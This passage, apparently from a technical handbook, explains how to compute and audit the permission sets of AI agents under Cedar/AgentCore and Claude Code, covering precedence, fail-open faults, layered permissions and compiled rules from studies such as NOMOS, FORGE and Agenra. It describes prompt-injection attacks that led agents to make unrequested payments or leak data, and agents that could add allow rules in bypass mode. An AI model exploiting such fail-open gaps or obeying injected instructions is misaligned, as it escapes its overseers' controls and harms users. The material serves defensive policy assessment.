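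With the gate in place, the agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs, 3 without a file and 2 with the rules file. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked every request. With the neutral file and no gate, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service refused 3 of those.

These numbers can't show whether the rules file discouraged anything, because an error in Dhuri's run script put both the runs with the rules file and those without any file behind the gate at these three boundaries. Each condition had only 15 runs at each boundary, and Dhuri scored everything alone. Dhuri also deliberately switched off the agents' own permission prompts, so the study doesn't measure what those would have stopped.

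The results on ordinary programming tasks, which added a fourth agent, Gemini CLI, were more telling. With the rules file, Codex CLI's pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' rates changed by less than 2.5 points. Under the rules, agents had to implement exactly what each task specified, but also to require an idempotency key, a code that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice, wherever a caller might retry. Codex CLI added the key to routes whose tasks hadn't mentioned one. Dhuri accepts that the text supports this reading. An assessor can't derive a set of permitted actions from such a rule if two agents act on it differently.

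Written requests are still worth recording in the assessor's notes, because they show what somebody intended. If the retailer's system prompt included a request to keep refunds below 200, P would still include refunds up to 500, and those from 200 to 500 would be a gap.

### How Cedar reaches a decision

Cedar is an open-source language for authorisation policies. AWS uses it in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a policy engine outside the agent's code checks every request that passes through an AgentCore gateway. Each Cedar policy has an effect, which is either `permit` or `forbid`, and a scope, which names the principal, action and resource the policy applies to. It can also have a condition, which may refer to the arguments of the tool call (AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*).

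The engine evaluates a request in three steps:

1. If the request satisfies any `forbid` policy, the answer is deny.
2. Otherwise, if it satisfies any `permit` policy, the answer is allow.
3. Otherwise, the answer is deny.

In terms of sets, where permit₁ stands for all the requests that satisfy the first `permit` policy, and so on:

P = (permit₁ ∪ permit₂ ∪ …) \ (forbid₁ ∪ forbid₂ ∪ …)

The order of the policies doesn't matter, because a union is the same in any order. AWS has proved by automated reasoning that Cedar's authoriser has this property, denies by default, and lets a `forbid` override a `permit`. An assessor can therefore predict that adding a `permit` will either enlarge P or leave it unchanged, and that adding a `forbid` will either shrink P or leave it unchanged.

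If the retailer rewrote its rules in Cedar, the first four would become `permit` policies, with conditions on the refund amount and the email address. A refund of 600 would satisfy none of them and fail in step 3. Every call to `fetch_url`, `run_script` and `purge_customer`, which the retailer currently allows by default, would fail there too.

Cedar also makes its decisions easy to trace. With each answer it returns the policies that determined it, and an empty list beside a deny means that no policy matched. AgentCore logs its policy decisions, so an assessor can often see which rule did the work without reconstructing it. When AgentCore drafts a policy from a description in plain English, it also checks for drafts that permit too much, permit too little or contain impossible conditions. (The next section covers Cedar Analysis, a tool for examining policies.)

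AgentCore accepts a second language, Dogwood, in which a decision can depend on earlier events in the session. For example, a policy can require an approval before a transfer, or keep a running total under a budget. P then changes during the session, and its entries need conditions, such as "transfer, once someone has approved it".

### How Claude Code combines its settings

Claude Code has three lists of rules. Allow rules let an action run without the user's approval, ask rules require that approval, and deny rules block the action. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides, even if another rule is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for every `aws` command blocks `aws s3 ls` even if an allow rule names that exact command.

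The rules come from several places. For a setting with a single value, the highest of these levels wins, according to Anthropic:

1. managed settings, which an organisation deploys to its developers
2. settings passed on the command line for one session
3. the developer's own settings for the project
4. the settings that a team shares through the project's repository
5. the developer's settings for all projects

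Permission rules work differently, because lists from different levels merge. A deny rule at any level blocks the action, and an allow rule at any level can grant it. If D, Q and A are the sets of actions that the merged deny, ask and allow lists match, then:

- Claude Code refuses the actions in D.
- It asks about those in Q \ D.
- It runs those in A \ (Q ∪ D) without asking.
- For all other actions, the outcome depends on built-in rules and the permission mode.

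The mode is therefore the closest thing Claude Code has to a default decision. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In `dontAsk` mode, it refuses any action it would otherwise have to ask about. In auto mode, a classifier model, rather than the user, reviews the action. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions have started in auto mode unless something selects another mode, according to Soldani. Mode names can mislead, as a later section explains, so the record should describe what the mode does.

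Approval prompts and classifiers make P, the set of permitted actions, uncertain. An action that needs approval happens if the user clicks yes, and the configuration file doesn't show whether they will. It helps to compute P twice, counting these actions first as permitted and then as refused. The larger set shows what could happen if the user or the classifier approved everything. The smaller set is accurate for an unattended run that refuses these actions instead of asking.

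Some permissions don't appear in any file. In Manual mode, Claude Code runs a fixed set of commands classed as read-only, such as `cat` and `grep`, without asking, except in certain risky forms. The developer can't edit this set but can add ask or deny rules for individual commands. P can also grow when a developer approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, because Claude Code then saves an allow rule in the developer's own settings for that project. Two developers with identical company policies can therefore have different permissions within a week, so the assessor needs the files from the machine being assessed.

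Organisations can use the managed setting `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` to make Claude Code ignore permission rules from every other level. That includes deny rules, so a team that had blocked access to its own secrets would lose that protection unless an administrator copied the rule into the managed settings, as Anthropic's *managed settings* page advises.

An organisation can deliver managed settings from an online console, through device-management software or in a file on each machine. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain. If a security team puts a deny list in a file on every machine and a colleague later sets the default model in the console, the deny list stops applying because the console outranks the file. Claude Code shows no warning, although its `/status` command lists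 the source it skipped. Administrators can set Claude Code to merge the sources instead.

Extensions can also change what the policy permits. A hook, a script that runs before a tool call, can block a call that the rules allow, but it can't approve one that a deny rule blocks. A mod, which is code that runs inside Claude Code, can approve such a call when the machine has no managed settings and the user isn't signed in with a Team or Enterprise account. Soldani advises treating an installed mod as part of the permission system.

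What the policy permits also depends on where the session runs. A cloud session doesn't read the developer's personal settings or a managed file stored on the developer's machine, so an assessor who computed P on a laptop would have to recompute it for the cloud.

### When the policy itself is broken

A control fails open if a fault makes it permit what it should refuse, and fails closed if a fault makes it refuse what it should permit. The table lists some of the faults that Anthropic and Soldani describe for recent versions of Claude Code.

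| Fault | What Claude Code does | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| A managed policy file isn't valid JSON | Refuses to start | Closed |
| The operating system denies access to the managed file, and no other administrator's source supplies a policy | Starts without the policy | Open |
| One managed deny rule is malformed | Skips that rule and warns | Open for that rule |
| The whole managed deny list is unreadable | Withholds the managed allow rules too | Closed |
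| The managed list of blocked MCP servers is invalid | Drops the list | Open |
| The managed list of approved MCP servers is invalid | Treats the list as empty | Closed |

If an administrator restricts access to a policy file so tightly that developers' accounts can't read it, those machines may end up with no policy. That mistake shows up as a line in `/status`, which somebody has to look for. A missing bracket in the same file would stop everyone from working, so it will be noticed within minutes.

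If a deny list has no readable entries, it removes nothing from P and so blocks nothing, while an allowlist in the same state adds nothing to P and so blocks everything it governs, including legitimate work. This difference is why Saltzer and Schroeder preferred explicit permission. Anthropic deliberately made the unreadable deny list in the table an exception by withholding the grants written alongside the restrictions.

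The sample policy in the first version of Soldani's handbook set `strictKnownMarketplaces`, the list of approved plugin sources, to `true`, which is not a valid value. Newer versions of Claude Code treat it as an empty list and block every source, including Anthropic's own. Older versions dropped the setting and did not restrict sources. The policy also restricted Claude Code to the managed list of approved MCP servers, but didn't include such a list. Without one, Claude Code loads every server that isn't explicitly blocked. The second version of the handbook corrects both errors.

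User and project settings files get less protection than managed ones. If one of them isn't valid JSON, an interactive session shows a dialog that lets the user fix the file or continue without it. An unattended run skips the file without showing a dialog, so any deny rules in it don't apply to that run. Rules from the console's policy can also be missing when a session starts, because by default Claude Code waits for that policy only after a fresh sign-in, and then for at most five seconds. Administrators can make it wait for the policy.

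Cedar skips any policy that causes an error, and its source code describes the decision as the same as if that policy did not exist. Skipping a `permit` is safe because it grants nothing, but skipping a `forbid` can let through a request that should be blocked. Suppose one policy permits everything and another forbids any request that doesn't come from the administrators' network. If the application leaves out the field that identifies the network, the `forbid` causes an error, Cedar skips it, and the request succeeds. One Cloud Please, a practitioner's blog, suggests that the condition first test whether the field exists, and that the application refuse any request whose evaluation produced errors, which Cedar reports with its answer. Checking policies against a schema of the expected fields can catch many such mistakes earlier.

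### Layers that permit more together

Two sensible policies can have a combined effect that neither author wanted. In Claude Code, an administrator might add an ask rule for all shell commands so that a person sees each one. A colleague might then switch on the sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict the files and network addresses that shell commands can reach. By default, Claude Code treats the sandbox as a substitute for that general ask rule, so sandboxed commands run without a prompt except in plan mode. The colleague has then removed the administrator's human check, perhaps without knowing it existed.

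Allow rules for web addresses can also permit more than they appear to. A rule that lets Claude Code's page-fetching tool visit a domain also adds that domain to the sandbox's list of permitted addresses. Shell commands can then contact the domain too, and some of them can upload files, so a rule meant to let the agent read documentation also gives it a way to send data out.

Android is a well-studied precedent, in which access to a file depends on two main layers. The first is a mandatory policy that the phone's maker sets and apps can't change. The second is a set of discretionary permissions, which a file's owner can grant to others. Some permissions that users give to apps also become discretionary permissions. Both layers must allow an action, so adding a layer seems as if it could only make the system stricter.

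*PolyScope* (Lee, Enck and colleagues, 2020) showed why it is misleading to treat current permissions as fixed. The mandatory rules were coarse, and device makers often relied on discretionary permissions for finer restrictions. But an attacker's app could change some of those permissions by acquiring more for itself or by granting a system service access to its own folders, which the paper calls permission expansion. If MAC is what the mandatory policy allows and DAC is what the discretionary permissions currently allow, a simple reading gives MAC ∩ DAC. The more realistic set is MAC ∩ DAC*, where DAC* also includes every permission the attacker could obtain or grant.

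A study of seven freshly installed Android releases counted integrity violations, cases in which the policy lets an attacker modify something that a more trusted program may use. Permission expansion increased the count by 122% to 1,550%. Other settings ruled out an attack in 14% to 21% of the violations. The rest were candidates for testing, though most would probably prove harmless. Manual analysis found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in phone makers' releases, one of which could be exploited only with permission expansion.

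The method used for Android also works for agents, although the Android figures don't apply to them. For each layer of an agent's policy, the assessor should check who can change it, and whether the agent itself can. In its `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code skips permission prompts even for writes to the folder that holds a project's settings. An agent in that mode could add an allow rule that still applies in later sessions run in a stricter mode.

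### Computing and recording P

The following procedure produces P for one agent in one setting.

1. Fix the setting. Note the agent's version, account and permission mode, where it runs, and whether a person is present to answer questions. Versions matter because the products change quickly. Between August and November 2026, Claude Code's documentation gained 41 pages and lost 29, by Soldani's count.
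2. Collect every source of rules, including command-line options, saved approvals, hooks, mods and policies that arrive over the network. Keep a dated copy of each.
3. Move written requests to the model into a separate list of intentions.
4. Check which sources the program loaded and which entries it dropped. In Claude Code, `/status` shows the sources and `claude doctor` shows the rejected entries. With Cedar, validate the policies against the schema and look for evaluation errors.
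5. Write down how the engine combines rules, what it does when none matches, and what it does when a rule fails.
6. Take each tool in the inventory and divide its actions wherever a rule draws a line. Record a decision for each class and the rule, mode or default behind it. Mark actions that need approval separately.
7. Try calls on both sides of each line in a test environment. For the retailer's refund limit, that means amounts of 499.99 and 500.
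8. Note who can change each source, and recompute P with the changes that the agent or an outsider could make.

If a test in step 7 contradicts the reading in step 6, the assessor should record the observed behaviour and then look for the cause, which may be a skipped file or a misread rule. For the retailer's assistant, the record would look like this:

| Actions | Decision | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
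| `read_inbox`, any call | Allow | Rule 1 |
| `lookup_customer`, any customer | Allow | Rule 2 |
| `issue_refund`, below 500 | Allow | Rule 3 |
| `issue_refund`, 500 or more | Deny | Rule 3 |
| `send_email`, to the address on the customer's record | Allow | Rule 4 |
| `send_email`, to any other address | Deny | Rule 4 |
| `fetch_url`, any address | Allow | Default |
| `purge_customer`, any customer | Allow | Default |
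| `run_script`, any script | Allow | Default |

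## Matching the rules against the tools

The record for the retailer's assistant gives a decision for every tool call. It doesn't show which parts of a call the rules don't cover, and it has no line for rule 5 because that rule doesn't determine the decision for any call. To find both kinds of gap, the assessor has to check each tool against the rules and then each rule against the tools.

### The matching procedure

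The comparison needs the tool inventory, the rules, the way the engine combines them, and the default decision. It also needs a list of each tool's consequential arguments, meaning those whose value changes who is affected, how much is at stake or where data goes. A refund's amount and payee qualify. Free-text fields can qualify too, though they are easy to dismiss. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested an attack in which a banking agent tries to send a payment of zero with the user's private data in the memo line. The list should also include the number of calls, although no schema has a field for it.

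For each tool in the inventory:

1. List its consequential arguments and add "number of calls".
2. Find every rule that covers the tool, whether by its exact name and server or through a wildcard.
3. For each item from step 1, note which of those rules limit it. If none does, mark the item as open.
4. Divide the tool's calls into classes wherever a rule draws a line, and work out which rule decides each class. If no rule matches, write "default".

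For each rule:

5. Find the tools in the inventory that it covers. If there are none, the rule matches nothing.
6. Check that those tools have the arguments the rule refers to.
7. Check that at least one possible call meets the rule's condition.
8. Delete the rule on paper and see whether any decision changes.

Let match(r) be the set of actions that rule r applies to. The actions that only the default decides are then

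M \ (match(r₁) ∪ match(r₂) ∪ … ∪ match(rₙ))

and a rule matches nothing if match(r) ∩ E is empty. With seven tools and five rules, the retailer's assessor has 35 pairs to compare, which takes a few minutes by hand.

### The example agent

The table shows the result of steps 1 to 4.

| Tool | Rule | Limited | Open | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | 1 | Nothing | Which messages, number of calls | Rule 1 |
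| `lookup_customer` | 2 | Nothing | Which customer, number of calls | Rule 2 |
| `issue_refund` | 3 | Amount | Payee, number of calls | Rule 3 |
| `send_email` | 4 | Recipient | Text, number of calls | Rule 4 |
| `fetch_url` | None | Nothing | Address, number of calls | Default (allow) |
| `purge_customer` | None | Nothing | Which customer, number of calls | Default (allow) |
| `run_script` | None | Nothing | Script, number of calls | Default (allow) |

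Four of the seven tools have a rule. The other three can erase records, run code and contact any website, and the default applies to every call to them.

Steps 5 to 8 start from the rules.

| Rule | Tool it matches | What changes without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_inbox` | Nothing, because the default allows the same calls |
| 2 | `lookup_customer` | Nothing, for the same reason |
| 3 | `issue_refund` | Refunds of 500 or more go through |
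| 4 | `send_email` | The agent can write to any address |
| 5 | None | Nothing |

Only rules 3 and 4 currently affect what the assistant can do. Rules 1 and 2 are worth keeping because they would matter under a deny default. Rule 5 is faulty. It was meant to stop the agent from deleting customers, but it stopped having any effect when the tool was renamed `purge_customer`. The rename caused no error because calls no longer used the old name and the default allowed the new one.

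Many of the open cells are harmless. A support assistant has to read all its messages, and nobody would limit how often it does so. The open cells for `issue_refund` are more worrying. Rule 3 permits a refund of 499.99 to any customer but doesn't limit the number of refunds, so the assistant could issue twenty of them, totaling 9,999.80.

Yu and colleagues observed a similar failure in a simulated bank. Their policy allowed payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, so their gate blocked payments to an attacker's unknown account but allowed payments to past payees even when a hostile instruction had ordered them. With one model, these included four payments of $10,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question.

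### Switching the default to deny

With a deny default, the retailer's agent can no longer call `purge_customer`, `fetch_url` or `run_script`. Blocking `run_script` is especially important because a script could do what the other tools do. Any tool connected later also stays blocked until a rule permits it.

The switch will probably break something. If the assistant uses `fetch_url` to check parcels on a courier's website, those checks fail until the retailer adds a rule that allows the courier's domain. The team that runs the assistant has to explain why the assistant needs each of the three tools, and may find that nobody knows why it has `run_script`.

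A trial run can show what enforcing a policy would break. AWS's AgentCore platform, whose gateway checks tool calls against Cedar policies, has a `LOG_ONLY` mode that AWS says lets a team see what a policy would decide before enforcing it. A week of logs would show how often the assistant uses the three tools and for what, but they might miss a rare legitimate use.

Rule 5 still matches nothing after the switch, but the default now denies `purge_customer`. The retailer should correct the name anyway. If somebody later adds a rule that allows all the customer tools, a working deny rule would still block `purge_customer` in any engine where deny overrides allow.

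Renaming a tool also becomes less dangerous. If a developer renames `issue_refund` under a deny default, refunds stop and customers soon complain.

The deny default doesn't limit the payee or the number of refunds, because rule 3 permits those calls. To limit them, the retailer needs rules that take earlier calls into account. According to InfoQ (2026), a condition in Dogwood, AgentCore's second policy language, can test whether something happened within a period, how many times it happened, how many different values occurred, or what those values add up to.

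AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives examples for a tool that transfers money, and three of them would suit refunds:

- A cap on calls refuses the fourth transfer within five minutes.
- A budget refuses a transfer if it would bring the total for the last five minutes to 3,000 or more.
- A payee check permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned within the last hour.

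All three have weaknesses in the retailer's case. The cap and the budget apply within one session, and AWS warns that a caller who controls the session ID can reset the count by starting a new session. If the assistant opens a session for each incoming email, twenty emails produce twenty separate counts. The payee check stops the agent from inventing an account, but rule 2 lets it look up any customer, so an attacker could send an email telling it to look up the attacker's own record first.

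### Checking the match by machine

AgentCore automates parts of this procedure. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AgentCore generates a Cedar schema from the gateway's MCP tool manifest, and policies can refer only to what the schema defines. Cedar then validates each policy against the schema, which catches names of tools and arguments that don't exist. If the retailer tried to add a policy forbidding `delete_customer`, validation would reject it.

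AWS's *Policy create and update* explains that these schema checks run whenever somebody creates or updates a policy, and that they cover every gateway that uses the policy engine. If the validation mode is `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`, a deeper analysis of the new policy together with all the existing ones also runs then. The retailer's rule was correct at first, but the tool later changed, so an assessor should repeat the validation whenever the tool list changes.

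According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AgentCore leaves a tool out of the list it returns to the agent if the policies would always deny that tool. An assessor who lists tools through the gateway will therefore miss these tools, so the inventory should come from the servers behind the gateway.

A generated schema also contains only what the tools' developers declared. In *Agenra*, a paper on a policy language for agents, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it performs. Their monitor then allowed a deletion that the registration didn't mention. Comparing rules with declarations can't find this kind of error.

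#### What Cedar Analysis looks for

Validation checks that a policy refers to real tools and arguments. Cedar Analysis, which AWS has released as open source, examines what the policy means by translating it into a logical formula over the fields of a request, such as the customer's tier and the refund amount. A solver then searches for values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

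| Finding | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that never applies | Permit a refund if the customer's tier is Gold and the tier is Platinum | The tier has only one value, and the author meant "or" |
| A policy that always applies | Permit a discount if the quantity is at least 100, or below 100, or the customer is Platinum | Every quantity meets one of the first two conditions |
| A conflict | Permit refunds below 100 to Gold customers, but forbid refunds below 500 to Gold and Platinum customers | In Cedar, `forbid` wins, so the `permit` has no effect |
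| An update that permits more | Restrict an exception for limited-edition products to orders above 200 | Some limited-edition orders that were blocked now go through |

The first three correspond to steps 7 and 8 of the matching procedure. A person can spot them in a list of five rules but would struggle with five hundred, especially when two conflicting rules are in different files.

#### One check by hand

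In the last example in the table, the original policy permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items unless the order includes a limited-edition product. The new version applies that exception only if the order also exceeds 200 items. This loosens the policy, because orders of 50 to 200 items that include a limited-edition product now qualify for the discount. This example is the easiest to misread because adding a condition looks like tightening the policy.

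Let q be the quantity, and let L mean that the order includes a limited-edition product. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the two versions are:

Old = (q ≥ 50) ∧ ¬L

New = (q ≥ 50) ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)

The update permits more if some order satisfies New but not Old:

1. An order that fails Old has fewer than 50 items or includes a limited-edition product.
2. New requires at least 50 items, so the order must include a limited-edition product.
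3. For such an order, New also requires that the quantity not exceed 200.

The newly permitted orders are therefore those with a limited-edition product and between 50 and 200 items, such as AWS's example of an order for 73.

The update still permits everything that the old version permitted. An order that satisfies Old has at least 50 items and no limited-edition product, so the exception in New can't apply to it, and New permits it too. The update therefore only adds permissions, and Cedar Analysis reports it as "more permissive".

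The solver does the same for policies with dozens of fields, provided the translation into formulas is correct. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that subtle translation mistakes can silently make such an analysis unreliable, and that testing alone rarely catches them. Cedar's developers therefore prove each analysis correct in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AWS reports such a proof for the compiler that translates Cedar policies into formulas.

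### Defects in rules made from written policies

Many organisations start with a written policy, which a person or a program must turn into rules. Yu and colleagues built NOMOS, a compiler that uses a language model to write the rules and then checks them without one. They measured how often the model's rules were unfit to enforce.

NOMOS first splits the policy document into clauses. For each clause, a model proposes candidate rules that block certain tools either while a condition holds or until it holds. The conditions come from a fixed vocabulary of 34 across three customer-service domains. For each condition, a person records in tables which tools can clear it and which arguments it depends on. With these tables and the tool schemas, each check only has to compare sets of names.

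Yu and colleagues used the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The table shows the results of the checks on the candidates.

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) | What NOMOS does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Frees that tool |
| The rule demands confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 | Limits it to tools that change data |
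| The rule depends on an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 | Drops the link to that tool |
| No tool can ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 | Rejects the rule |
| The rule covers all tools and NOMOS can't narrow it | 11 | 2 | Rejects the rule |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) | |

All of these rules name real tools, so a check for misspelt names would pass them. The first defect is the most damaging. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. That included the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool.

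People can make the same mistake. AWS describes a Dogwood rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last completed one. If the person writing the rule refers to requested transfers instead of completed ones, the rule treats the current request as the previous transfer and blocks transfers permanently.

Only 10 of the 79 airline candidates and 5 of the 53 retail candidates became enforced rules. Most of the others were duplicates, because NOMOS runs the model five times on each policy and keeps what a majority of the runs agree on. It merged 42 duplicates in the airline set and 45 in the retail set. It rejected the remaining 27 airline and 3 retail candidates, a few of them because too few runs had produced them.

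A separate experiment compared the compiler's output with and without the checks on a fresh set of candidates. Without any checks, it produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which couldn't function, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which couldn't function. With all the checks, it produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, all of which could function. Even with a stronger, frontier model, 6 of 91 candidates depended on an argument the tool lacked.

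#### When the argument name is wrong

A rule that depends on a missing argument can either block every call to a tool or allow every call. In the airline and retail domains, it would block the tool permanently, which somebody would notice. Yu and colleagues found the opposite failure on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in what an agent reads. A rule prohibiting unknown recipients checked an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument was called `recipients`, so the rule let every email through.

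In AgentDojo's office suite, five of the six links between rules and tools were inactive for this reason. Attacks succeeded in 7.7% of cases with the gate and 7.3% without it. In the Slack suite, attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 cases. None succeeded after a further check replaced the faulty condition with a broader one. However, the broader condition rejects any target the user hasn't named, and much ordinary Slack work involves links and channels that the agent finds by reading. The share of ordinary Slack tasks that the agent completed therefore fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

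This is the reason for step 6. An assessor who matched only tool names would have recorded the email tool as covered.

#### Replaying old transcripts

A rule can pass all these checks and still be wrong. In a telecom domain that Yu and colleagues used for development, the policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model produced a rule with the right tool, the right arguments and a satisfiable condition, but the rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense.

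To catch such rules, NOMOS replays transcripts of the agent working without a gate and counts how many calls each rule would have refused in runs where the agent completed its task. The faulty rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The same condition also applied, correctly, to a tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. Repairs should therefore target the link between a rule and a tool, because deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful restriction.

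NOMOS flags a link between a rule and a tool if the rule refuses at least 90% of the tool's calls in successful runs. It flagged none in the airline and retail domains, where the highest refusal rate was 83.3% (5 of 6 calls). Most of these refusals were legitimate, because the agent had made a second change after a single confirmation and the gate requires one for each change. A refused call in a successful run is therefore a reason to check the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong. The method also can't be used to evaluate a rule whose tool never appears in a successful run, as happened with one airline tool.

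An assessor can do the same with the retailer's logs before switching the default. Replaying last month's calls against the new rules would show which legitimate calls those rules would block. It would show little about attacks unless the logs contain some.

#### The effect on violations

Far fewer of the agent's changes to data broke the policy when the compiled rules were in force. Yu and colleagues measured this with separate rules they had written by hand.

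| Domain | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 changes (66.3%) | 3 of 116 changes (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 changes (30.8%) | 40 of 582 changes (6.9%) |

The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the gate, which accounts for part of the improvement. Its success rate on a single attempt still went from 39.2% to 47.6%, though that difference could be chance, and its rate of succeeding in two, three or four repeated attempts rose significantly.

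The reduction is smaller, but still large, if the policy is read as letting a single confirmation cover several announced changes. The rates without the gate then drop to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the rates with it are 2.6% and 5.3%.

The rules also blocked some legitimate requests. The airline's policy states that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and the compiled rule blocked every call to the tool that modifies flights for basic economy bookings. But another clause allows these customers to change cabin while keeping their flights, and the same tool makes that change. The hand-written rules contained the same error, so comparing the two sets of rules did not reveal it, but checking the blocked calls against the full policy did.

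The company behind NOMOS hasn't released the compiler, so outsiders can't rerun the compilation. The paper does print every rule it enforced.

### More expressive rules, weaker checks

Standard Cedar policies consider only the current request, and the conditions in NOMOS come from a short list. These restrictions allow checks that are exact or need very little computation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer language for the rules of its monitor, FORGE. They are written in Datalog, a logic language from database research in which rules derive new facts from known ones.

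FORGE records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. A rule can then deny an email to an outside address if the email contains sensitive data and was influenced by untrusted input. Influence can be indirect, so one rule marks an event as tainted if it depends on a tainted event. A deny overrides an allow, and the default applies if the rules derive neither.

Policy writers can also check Datalog policies before deployment. According to Palumbo and colleagues, they can look for contradictions between allow and deny rules, find rules that a more general one makes redundant, and ask under what conditions the policy would block a sensitive action. The first two checks resemble Cedar Analysis's search for conflicting and redundant policies. An assessor could use the third to find out what would have to be true for `issue_refund` to go through, then compare the answer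 with what the retailer intended.

These analyses aren't always complete for rules that refer to themselves, as the rule for tainted events does, so they can miss things they are meant to find. A team that needs rules about where data came from may reasonably accept this, but a clean result gives less assurance than one from Cedar Analysis.

FORGE can also use a language model to translate a written policy into Datalog, and Palumbo and colleagues check the translation in two directions. Coverage means that every requirement in the text has at least one rule, and faithfulness means that every rule has a basis in the text. This is the same matching procedure, with the written policy in place of the tools. The coverage check can reveal a missing rule, but only if the requirement is in the written policy.

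Enforcing the translated rules improved results on τ²-bench, where the agents also had the written policy in their prompts. Averaged over three models, task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail. On AgentDojo, a set of rules about where an action's arguments came from cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. These figures measure enforcement, and as Yu and colleagues note, the FORGE work doesn't report how many defects its offline checks found, so nobody can compare those checks with NOMOS by the number of defects found.

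### Comparing versions of a policy that keeps count

In Cedar, adding a `permit` can't remove anything from P, but this no longer holds once permissions can run out. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of a task that is allowed to delete objects A and B once each. The monitor keeps an ordered list of permissions and uses the first one that matches the action and has uses left. The list has one permission to delete B, followed by one to delete A.

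Suppose somebody widens the first permission to cover either object. If the agent deletes A first, the monitor counts the deletion against the widened permission, and the agent can't then delete B, even though this legitimate sequence worked before. The agent can also delete A twice, once with each permission, which the original policy ruled out.

Agenra checks such changes by comparing whole sequences of calls. It certifies a revision if it can prove that the new policy still allows every sequence the old one allowed. The proofs use Lean and cover the code that makes the decisions, but not all of the surrounding software. On 51 revisions, Agenra certified all 21 that kept every workflow intact and none of the 30 that didn't. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote these revisions themselves, so the result doesn't show how well the checks would work on changes made by real teams. Agenra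 also certified one change from a real product, in which an app builder raised its free quota from five messages to ten.

A certified revision isn't necessarily safe. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is allowed to send a report only once. Raising the limit to two keeps every existing workflow working, so the change passes, even though the agent can now send the report twice. If the retailer adopts a cap on refunds and later raises it, the assessor needs to ask separately whether the old limit was there for a reason.

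### Rules that nobody wrote

Proofs about a set of rules can't show that the set includes every necessary rule. After switching its default to deny, the retailer could translate its policy into Cedar and run every check described above. Rule 3 would pass, because it names a real tool and a real argument, some refunds satisfy it and others don't, and it conflicts with no other rule. The agent could still make twenty refunds of 499.99 to the same stranger.

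Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their verified monitor "cannot recover an omitted requirement", and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their system, FORGE.

One example comes from Agenra's own development, where the task was to remove the private fields from a report and email the rest to Alice. The original policy required that the text be public and that it go to Alice's address, but not that it come from the step that removes the private fields, so other public text could go out in its place. When the team replayed calls that agents had proposed during tests, the original policy allowed five emails of this kind. A new rule about the text's origin blocked all five and still allowed every legitimate order of steps. But the new rule covered only the last step, so it took another rule to stop an agent from passing an attacker's text through the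 removal step and sending the result.

The objection holds for the machine checks, but it applies less to the procedure as a whole, because steps 1 to 4 start from the tools. An assessor following them lists the payee of a refund whether or not a rule covers it, and leaves a blank if none does. The blank doesn't show whether the omission was an oversight. The steps also depend on the inventory, so if the assessor fails to recognise an argument as consequential, there will be no blank to investigate.

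A deny default blocks tools that have no rule, but it doesn't help when a rule that permits something is missing a condition, as in rule 3 or Agenra's original policy.

The assessor can also find missing rules by checking written policies and the list of written requests to the model. Each requirement on the list should have a rule. NOMOS works through a policy document clause by clause, but it extracted candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy. Of the 40 retail violations that remained with the gate in place, 21 broke one of two requirements for which the compiler had produced no rule, one of which concerned where refunds may go.

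Two sets of rules can agree because they omit the same thing. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used to count violations also lacked both requirements at first. They noticed only after asking a second model to judge 160 sampled calls and investigating each disagreement. Once they added the two rules, the retail violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour hadn't changed.

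People who know the business would need to fill in the remaining blanks. For `issue_refund`, the assessor would ask the retailer's finance team who may receive a refund and how many one customer can get. Suppose the team says that refunds go only to the customer who placed the order and never exceed what they paid. Rule 3 can't express that because the call doesn't identify an order to check against. The retailer would first need to add an order number to the tool's arguments, as the refund tool in one of AWS's examples does.

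## Routes that do not pass the policy check

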